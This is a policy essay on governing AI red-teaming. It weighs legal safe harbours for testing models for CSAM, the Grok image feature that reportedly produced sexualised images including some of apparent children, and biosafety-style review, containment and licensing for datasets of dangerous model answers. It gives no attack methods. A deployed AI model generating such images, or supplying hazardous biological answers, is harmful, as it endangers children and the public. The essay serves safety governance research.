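Many of the most widely used models run on American servers, and a British authorisation would not bind an American prosecutor. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has argued that Congress should create a *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection from prosecution for companies that test their models for CSAM in good faith. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, she reasons that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so the law should encourage those companies to make the models as safe as they can.

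The same article notes that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. A safe harbour for developers would do little about those models, since the people who use them to make CSAM do not want them tested. It would help with mainstream products, which might produce illegal images without their makers realising.

These arguments gained attention after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025, Musk's social network X launched a Grok feature for editing images. A letter from 48 British members of Parliament, published in TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that the feature produced three million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show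 children. Investigations followed abroad, and Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes renewed pressure on American lawmakers.

Pfefferkorn then called for immediate congressional hearings and a safe harbour for responsible testing. According to Newser's summary of her article, she compares AI testers with computer security researchers, whom the US Justice Department moved to protect in 2022, after major Russian hacks. The 2022 change was a policy about which cases federal prosecutors should bring, so a later administration can rewrite it. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a law, which would be more secure.

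The Grok case provides only limited support for a safe harbour. The campaign group estimated that fewer than one in a hundred of the sexualised images appeared to depict a child. xAI could have tested the feature on photographs of consenting adults, probably without breaking any law, and would have had a good chance of finding that it undressed people on request. The members of Parliament complained of "little evidence that these risks were considered at all". If a company does not run the tests it can already run lawfully, a safe harbour may not lead it to test more.

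A federal law might not be enough for companies that want to test, because American states have their own laws against CSAM. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states to create a good-faith safe harbour for work to prevent CSAM, make clear that their laws cover AI-generated material, and clarify when an attempt is a crime. Clearer rules on attempts could help the police pursue someone whose requests a chatbot had blocked, but they could also increase the legal risk for testers, who send the same kinds of request and may also be blocked. A state that adopted the rule on attempts without the safe harbour could therefore discourage testing.

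Congress has meanwhile considered related bills, though none is aimed at red teams. The US House of Representatives' *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2026), introduced on 5 March, would limit the liability of certain companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. A companion bill reached the Senate floor on 20 May, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports on an earlier bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, which concerned removing CSAM from the data companies use to train models. The storage bill is still a useful precedent for red teaming, because it rests on the premise that some organisations need to hold illegal material for a lawful purpose and may need protection while they do so.

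### Protection from companies

Most red teams don't intend to produce anything illegal and are more likely to worry that a company will close their account or sue them for breaking its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise not to ban or sue independent researchers who test their systems in good faith. The Federation of American Scientists drew on this proposal in urging Congress to protect such researchers. It argued that companies' safety teams are too small to find every risk in a general-purpose model, while thousands of university researchers are eager to help.

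The proposal would have helped the practitioner who told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory because of its red-teaming study. It would not help anyone who produced CSAM, because the state could still prosecute even if the company gave up its own right to sue.

The company's promise also helps much less when the model runs on the tester's own machine. A student who has downloaded an uncensored model has no account for the developer to close. The student might break the model's licence, but the main remaining legal risk comes from criminal law. In many projects, the promise would cover only part of the work. If the student uses the downloaded model to write test prompts and then sends them to a commercial chatbot, the promise would cover sending the prompts but not writing them.

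The table compares the three kinds of protection.

| | UK testing defence | Pfefferkorn's safe harbour | Longpre and colleagues' safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would provide it | Ministers, under regulations that Parliament approves | Congress | AI companies |
| Who would benefit | Testers whom the Secretary of State has authorised | AI developers that test responsibly | Independent researchers acting in good faith |
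| Main threat it addresses | Prosecution for listed offences | Prosecution over CSAM created in testing | Account bans and lawsuits |
| Value to someone testing a model on their own computer | High, if the authorisation covers the work | Depends on whether the law covers people other than developers | Low |

### Named testers or general conditions

The UK has chosen to license named testers. The alternative is a law that protects anyone who meets published conditions, such as registering the test beforehand, using an isolated computer, keeping a log and deleting illegal output by a deadline.

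With a licence, testers know before they begin what they are allowed to do. If the police find illegal images on a charity's computer, they can check whether the charity was licensed and whether its licence covered the test. Licensing also limits how many people handle the images. The United States already takes this approach to dangerous microbes and toxins, requiring anyone who holds them to register with the government.

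The scheme mostly disadvantages people without connections. Ministers may find it easier to approve a large developer or an established charity than two researchers with an unusual method. A licensed developer would also be testing its own product, and might be reluctant to publish what it found. If only developers and a few friendly organisations received licences, the scheme could legalise testing without making it independent.

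General conditions would let more people take part and leave less to a minister's preferences. But a tester might learn only in court whether the precautions had been good enough. General conditions would also be easier to abuse. Somebody who collected CSAM could keep a log, write a research plan and claim to be studying AI safety. Investigators would then have to work out whether the claim was true, which could delay the case even if the claim eventually failed.

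The argument for named testers is much stronger for CSAM than for test material that is lawful to possess, such as insults or fraudulent emails. Offenders have an obvious reason to pose as researchers, and a few well-equipped organisations could test many models, so letting everybody join would add fairly little.

The UK could keep licensing but make it less unfair. Section 111 is broad enough for the regulations to set criteria that any applicant could try to meet. The government could also publish the names of authorised organisations, give reasons for refusals and decide applications by a deadline. An authorised charity could run tests designed by outside researchers, who would receive the results without handling the images.

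### Whether testing should be compulsory

British campaigners welcomed the new defence but objected that companies could ignore it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, said testing "cannot be optional" and called for a mandatory duty on developers, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). In March 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation also asked for an AI bill requiring companies to assess their systems before release.

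The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that 78% of 2,204 British adults surveyed said companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing a product. The charity published the survey as part of its campaign, and the survey statement was about harm in general. The result is good evidence that people want companies to test, but little evidence of who they think should be allowed to create illegal images in the process.

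The government has not committed to compulsory testing for CSAM. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether it would consider this, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied in a written answer that "no option is off the table" and pointed to the testing measures already in the bill.

The Grok case showed that permission to test has no effect on a company that doesn't want to test. Compulsory testing would address this, and it could also stop companies that skip the tests from gaining an advantage over careful rivals by launching sooner. The main practical objection is that the duty would have to wait until the regulations gave companies a defence. Before then, Parliament would be requiring companies to risk committing a crime by testing whether their models produced CSAM.

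Small developers would need help as well, because few could build a secure facility or look after staff who had to view such images. They could pay an authorised charity to run the tests, though the charity would then depend on fees from the companies whose products it was judging. Funding the charity through a levy on the whole industry would avoid that dependence.

A duty would also need a standard that a model could meet. The Internet Watch Foundation wants tests to ensure that systems "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". No test before release could rule out every later alteration to an open-weight image model, so the standard, read literally, would amount to a ban on releasing such models. Parliament could decide that a ban was justified, but it should do so openly and not leave the decision to whoever writes the test. A more modest duty would require the maker to test the model as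 released, try the alterations offenders are known to use, and remove abuse imagery from the training data.

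## July 2026: the new US biology policy and how far biosafety review fits AI testing

The 2025 US executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* gave the president's science office 120 days to replace the 2024 rules on dual-use research. It also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could seriously harm society by making a disease-causing agent more dangerous. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

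The deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on drafts, told Reason (2025) it was "very disappointing". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July.

### What the policy bans and who has to sign

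The policy sorts risky work into four kinds.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results, and could do serious harm to society | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: work that "could potentially" have one of those results and do such harm | Allowed if an independent body's review shows that it is not the prohibited kind |
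| Life-science research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other research that could threaten public health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the funder assesses the threat and the institution's ability to manage it |

The seven results resemble the 2004 Fink report's list, with additions such as recreating an extinct microbe. The new policy almost certainly rules out a repeat of Fouchier's bird-flu experiment, which the 2024 rules might have allowed.

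The policy also drops lists of microbes, so it could cover the Australian mousepox experiment, which the earlier lists did not cover. Under the policy, serious harm to society "could include an information hazard", such as a method that someone might apply to smallpox.

A researcher who applies for federal funding must state in writing whether the project fits either gain-of-function definition. If it might, she weighs the risks and benefits with a new committee at her institution, which must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. A designated official then certifies the application, and the funding agency checks the researcher's answer and looks for cases she missed. A single government-wide body reviews the potentially dangerous proposals, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each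 year.

If a funded experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report the problem can end her current funding and bar her from federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may also treat her violation as her employer's. Grant agreements must state that compliance is material to payment, so an institution that falsely certifies compliance could be sued for defrauding the government.

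Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Projects that NIH had already flagged stay suspended until the guidance and review procedures are ready (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

### Reactions from scientists and biosafety advocates

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight of pathogen research but objected to the policy's broad definitions, high penalties and unclear line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" work. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

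The complaint about wording is more persuasive from someone who wants stricter rules than from a society of microbiologists, which has an interest in microbiology going ahead. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) also quotes the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases.

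The glowing *Salmonella* illustrates their concern. If the microbiologist adds a gene for resistance to a useful antibiotic, she produces one of the seven results. Government funding then depends on whether the experiment could seriously harm society, and whether the risk is "substantial" or merely "non-trivial". The policy doesn't quantify either term. A cautious university might tell her to choose another marker gene, which would make little difference to her work but could be impossible for someone who studies drug resistance itself.

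Scientists had made the same complaint about the executive order in 2025, and the policy kept nearly the same seven results. Biosafety Now, which advocates strict control, called the charge of vagueness "nonsense" and argued that the 2024 policy, though very detailed, had failed to deal with the dangerous experiments. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, welcomed parts of the order but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

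The ban does not cover private research. The order asked for a strategy on such research within 180 days, and for a legislative proposal if the government lacked the necessary powers. According to the policy, stopping private research entirely would require a new law, and a working group will explore the options. For now, institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt the same oversight, and those that do not may find it harder to get federal money later.

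### Research that exists only on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor AI and biology, but the policy gives this group no power to review or stop a project.

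The university team's uncensored model wrote 1,000 answers to biological questions, 15 of them useful to an attacker. The gain-of-function rules cover research *with a biological agent*, and the team has none. Its work is also purely computational, so the policy would not prohibit it even if somebody classed it as life-science research. The team would not have to go to the federal review body or report within 24 hours if an answer was much more dangerous than expected, and none of this would change if all 1,000 answers were useful to an attacker.

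The position could change if the team sought federal money for a biology project with a laboratory in a country of concern. If a colleague wanted to make something described in one of the answers, that would also need review, but the review would cover only the laboratory proposal. Under the policy, institutions with federal life-science funding are to avoid publishing information that compromises national security, which might include the 15 answers. But the policy does not require anyone to check a dataset before the team uploads it.

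Some universities may look at computational work anyway. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) told staff that the policy applies to research done on computers as well as in living things and laboratory glassware. This is a fair reading of funded institutions' duty to compare all their life-science research with the policy's definitions, though a purely computational project would normally fall outside those definitions.

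The exemption makes some sense if the physical steps are the best place to stop an attack. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening of DNA orders. Someone who got a virus design from a model would still have to buy the DNA. But Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, expect AI to let people skip slow and expensive laboratory work. Screening DNA orders also wouldn't stop anyone from using a model's instructions for a chemical poison or a cyberattack.

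### Who reviews hazardous AI tests now

American research has many review boards. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, counted 11,913 registered human-subjects boards and 1,362 institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). AI testing has no comparable network, though a few bodies do some of this review work.

The review process at RAND's biosecurity centre fits AI testing most closely, since it covers AI in biology and starts before a project has funding. In 2020 Stanford University began making some AI grants conditional on a panel's review of the risks to society. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has separate ethics reviewers for papers that concern its referees, but by then the researchers have generated their data and may have put it online. Neither Stanford nor NeurIPS designed its review for files of dangerous answers from AI models.

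Human-subjects boards would be convenient for this work because nearly every university has one, but they exist to protect participants, and a machine-written file involves no participants. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation governing them, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. Misuse of published answers is such an effect, so considering it would exceed a board's role.

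Jordan therefore took the IBC as the main model for an AI committee, because IBCs deal with uncertain science and match the amount of review to the risk. Her committees would judge the harm a specific project might do, without ruling on the value of AI research in general. They would send the hardest cases to a federal committee and list projects in a public register like those for drug trials. Her proposal covers all AI research, which would be an enormous job. Reviewing only red teams that use unsafeguarded models would be much more manageable.

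### Review before the work starts

Asking questions early is as useful for AI-generated text as for viruses, but slow review is a problem for red teams. A virologist who expects to spend two years on a project can wait 90 days for a decision, but a red team can generate its material in an afternoon, and the developer may have replaced the chatbot the team wanted to test by the time a committee replies.

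A committee could avoid this by approving a protocol instead of each run. The protocol would specify the topics, the storage, who could read the answers and which kinds of model the team could use. The team could then switch to a newer model without applying again, unless the new one was clearly more capable in a dangerous topic. NIH's draft biosafety rules would let approval last up to three years, but one year seems long enough for language models.

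A protocol also needs a rule for stopping, like the biologists' duty to halt and report. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends stop conditions for self-driving laboratories, in which machines carry out experiments with little human help. A red team could similarly agree to pause if an expert rated any answer above a set level of danger. This would work only if the team generated answers in batches and read each batch before starting the next. If it produced half a million answers overnight, an expert would see the dangerous ones too late to pause.

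### Who should sit on the committee

Local reviewers know which server is badly configured and which student is untrained, just as an institutional biosafety committee knows the freezers in its labs. The case for including neighbours is weaker, because a leaked file can hurt people anywhere. The seats for outside members would be better filled by people who know the subject or the likely victims, such as a toxicologist for questions about poisons or a fraud investigator for questions about scams.

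Jordan wants people who understand AI systems to have real power on review committees, like the power veterinarians gained over time on animal research committees. Red teams seem to lack expertise outside computer science, since all 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were computer scientists. The new federal body for biology must include specialists in cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics as well as microbiology. Few universities could assemble such a group for an occasional AI project, so a shared national panel for difficult cases would be sensible. Jordan modeled such a panel on NIH's recombinant-DNA advisory committee, although NIH had turned that committee into a broader discussion forum in April 2019.

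Authority is a bigger problem than membership. Researchers obey an IBC because their institution wants to keep its grants, but an AI company can pay for its own tests. Jordan thought a federal AI committee would need explicit authority from Congress. Without a law, one option is to set conditions on access to restricted models. GovAI suggests requiring biosafety certification before anyone can use models with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities. Feldman and colleagues would rely on the vetting, training and ethics review that research institutions already do. GovAI also wants insurers and investors to consider biosafety standards. These measures could influence a company that needs a restricted model or outside money, but a company that downloads an uncensored model and pays its own staff needs neither.

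### What should trigger a review

A team needs to know which projects to send to the committee. Pannu and colleagues recommend defining dangerous AI abilities by what they enable, such as helping a virus evade immunity, rather than by naming particular pathogens. A list of pathogens goes out of date and can give false confidence. They would test first for abilities that could cause a pandemic, because evaluators cannot examine every possible misuse.

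This approach suits a red team's files well, because a question that mentions anthrax may be harmless, while a dangerous answer about handling microbes may not name one. But the reception of the 2026 policy shows a drawback of dropping lists. When researchers have to predict consequences, and their university can lose its funding if they are wrong, they may avoid useful work or send everything to the committee.

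A short list of subjects could settle the clear cases, and a more general question could settle the rest. The committee would review any project that asked a model for working instructions on poisons, pathogens or attacks on power stations, and any project on another subject that planned to have experts confirm which harmful answers worked. Projects that generated insults or spam would go ahead without review.

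Jordan proposes AI risk groups based on how severe a harm could be and whether people can prevent or treat it. The last two criteria separate some cases that look alike. A company can patch its chatbot if a prompt that defeats it leaks, but there may be nothing to patch if a method for making a poison leaks. The poison method therefore belongs in a higher group, even if both files have the same number of entries and came from the same model.

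### Containment and incident reports

Text differs most from microbes in how it can be contained. A laboratory can detect a stolen vial by counting, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Copied files also don't die out the way an escaped virus might. But nobody falls ill from reading a hazardous answer, and a team can encrypt the file or delete it in seconds.

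Biosafety levels could still be a useful pattern for matching the protection of red-team files to their danger. A file of insults might need only an ordinary password. Confirmed answers about poisons might need a computer with no internet connection, two named readers and a date for deletion. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a forum post, applies the standard American laboratory manual to AI and describes six steps. The first two identify the hazards of the microbe and those of the procedure. For a red team, these correspond to the danger in the answers and the danger in how the team handles them, for instance by sending them to an outside translation service. Later steps include consulting an outside expert and checking that staff are competent.

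As for the generating model, a helpful-only version needs containment, but one that is already public does not.

Rules for reporting accidents transfer more easily to AI testing. Under NIH's draft, institutions would have to report every incident in the two strictest kinds of laboratory, including potential exposures, but only the more serious ones at biosafety level 2. A red team could report any mishap with its most dangerous files, such as a labeller copying answers to a personal laptop, and handle lesser mistakes internally. GovAI proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology. A similar registry for test data would help because teams probably use the same cloud storage and make the same mistakes with its settings.

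Biosafety incident reporting would need two changes to fit AI testing. Teams would have to keep access logs and read them, because an infected student eventually develops symptoms but a stolen file may leave no sign. Reports should also stay confidential at first, because an early public notice that a university had lost a file of working poison recipes would send people looking for it.

### Review before publication

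The U.S. Government's biology policy mostly leaves publication decisions to journals. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and say whether their institution's committee reviewed the work. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for risky papers.

AI research has fewer places to apply such a check. A team can put a paper on a preprint server and the dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face the same evening, before any editor has seen either. The institution's reviewer is therefore the last person who can reliably stop an unsafe release, and should see the dataset as well as the paper.

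Conferences still have some influence because researchers want to present there. Jordan notes that journals may reject or retract studies that never had human-subjects approval. An AI conference could similarly ask authors who used an unsafeguarded model to state who reviewed the project, where the outputs are and which ones they released. Companies publish at conferences too, so this would affect some teams that need no grants. Authors could easily lie, but they would risk their reputations.

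Withholding details also does less harm in AI than it would have with the bird-flu papers, because an outside institute can still run new filters on the private answers.

### A licence for dangerous material

The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the 2002 law on listed microbes and toxins, is the closest American precedent for controlling dangerous material regardless of who funds the work. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the program as a model for licensing AI.

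A laboratory must register for each agent it wants to use and write plans for security, safety and emergencies. Inspectors visit before they approve the laboratory, and the FBI checks the backgrounds of people who will handle the agents. Inspectors return at least every three years to renew the registration and visit at least once in between, often unannounced.

Some experiments need separate permission, both to carry them out and to keep what they produce. Between January 2014 and December 2021, the programme received 113 requests about possible restricted experiments. Twenty met the definition, and officials refused eight of those. They were much firmer than the journal committee that had never rejected a paper on biosecurity grounds.

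Officials also suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take this as evidence that the programme reduces risk. These actions show that inspectors find serious violations and respond to them, but not how many accidents or thefts they prevented. Three former officials whom the pair interviewed all thought registration worked. Two had been inspectors for the programme, so they were well informed but not neutral.

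One interviewee said that a researcher at her laboratory faced a year's wait to register. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers in the programme said they had used research money for compulsory security upgrades, and over 20% reported effects on their collaborations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found contradictory evidence on whether the rules hold back useful research.

Licensing works best when few people have the material and inspectors can find it. Helpful-only models meet both conditions, but uncensored ones do not. A government could require anyone who holds a helpful-only model with dangerous abilities to register, protect the weights and accept inspections.

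The rule about keeping the products of an experiment is a better guide for red teams. For a short list of subjects, a licence could apply to anyone who pays experts to identify which answers work, and to anyone who keeps the resulting file, whichever model wrote the answers. The UK's plan to authorise named testers for illegal images follows similar reasoning. Few organisations would need either kind of licence.

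The programme's main weakness is that it covers only known agents and leaves out new pathogens that somebody might engineer. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list for the strictest controls but also requires a licence and a risk assessment for other potentially dangerous work. A red-team licence would need the same flexibility, because a subject that is harmless with this year's models may not be with next year's. It would also need inspectors who understand AI, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that governments have struggled to hire them.

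### Delay, box-ticking and small teams

Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that critics have for years described biology's review system as slow and opaque. Delay could be more harmful in AI testing, because the product may already be in use. If a company learns that its chatbot is giving people dangerous advice, a committee that meets once a month would be too slow to help.

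Approved protocols would remove most of the waiting, and a reviewer on call could handle urgent cases. The federal biology body is to have an expedited procedure of 30 days or less, which is quick for virology but too slow for AI testing. A better emergency rule would let the team reproduce the fault immediately, provided it secures the output and explains its actions to the committee within a few days. The rule should not let the team hire chemists to improve the model's answers in the meantime.

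Review can also become a form that everyone fills out the same way. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what "specific gap" another oversight committee would fill. Her question is reasonable for biology, where institutions already had biosafety committees and dual-use reviewers. The gap is clearer for hazardous test data, because many teams have nobody outside the project who looks at it.

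Filling the gap with paperwork would achieve little, because if every researcher answers "no" to the question about dangerous outputs, reviewers cannot use the form to tell careful teams from careless ones. The federal plan to audit some of the "no" answers is worth copying. An auditor who opened 20 datasets a year and found working instructions in three would learn far more than one who counted completed forms. The Institute for Progress suggested that NIH check a sample of reviews for completeness and publish examples of good ones.

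Review would burden small teams most. The Institute for Progress proposed letting institutions that need help request money for dual-use oversight in their grants, and giving institutional biosafety committees a shared online questionnaire. Both ideas would work for universities that test AI. Researchers without an institution would still need somewhere to apply, and a national panel could take their applications directly.

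The best protection for small teams is to exempt most of what they do. Two students testing an insult filter should be able to answer three questions, learn that they need no approval, and start the same afternoon.
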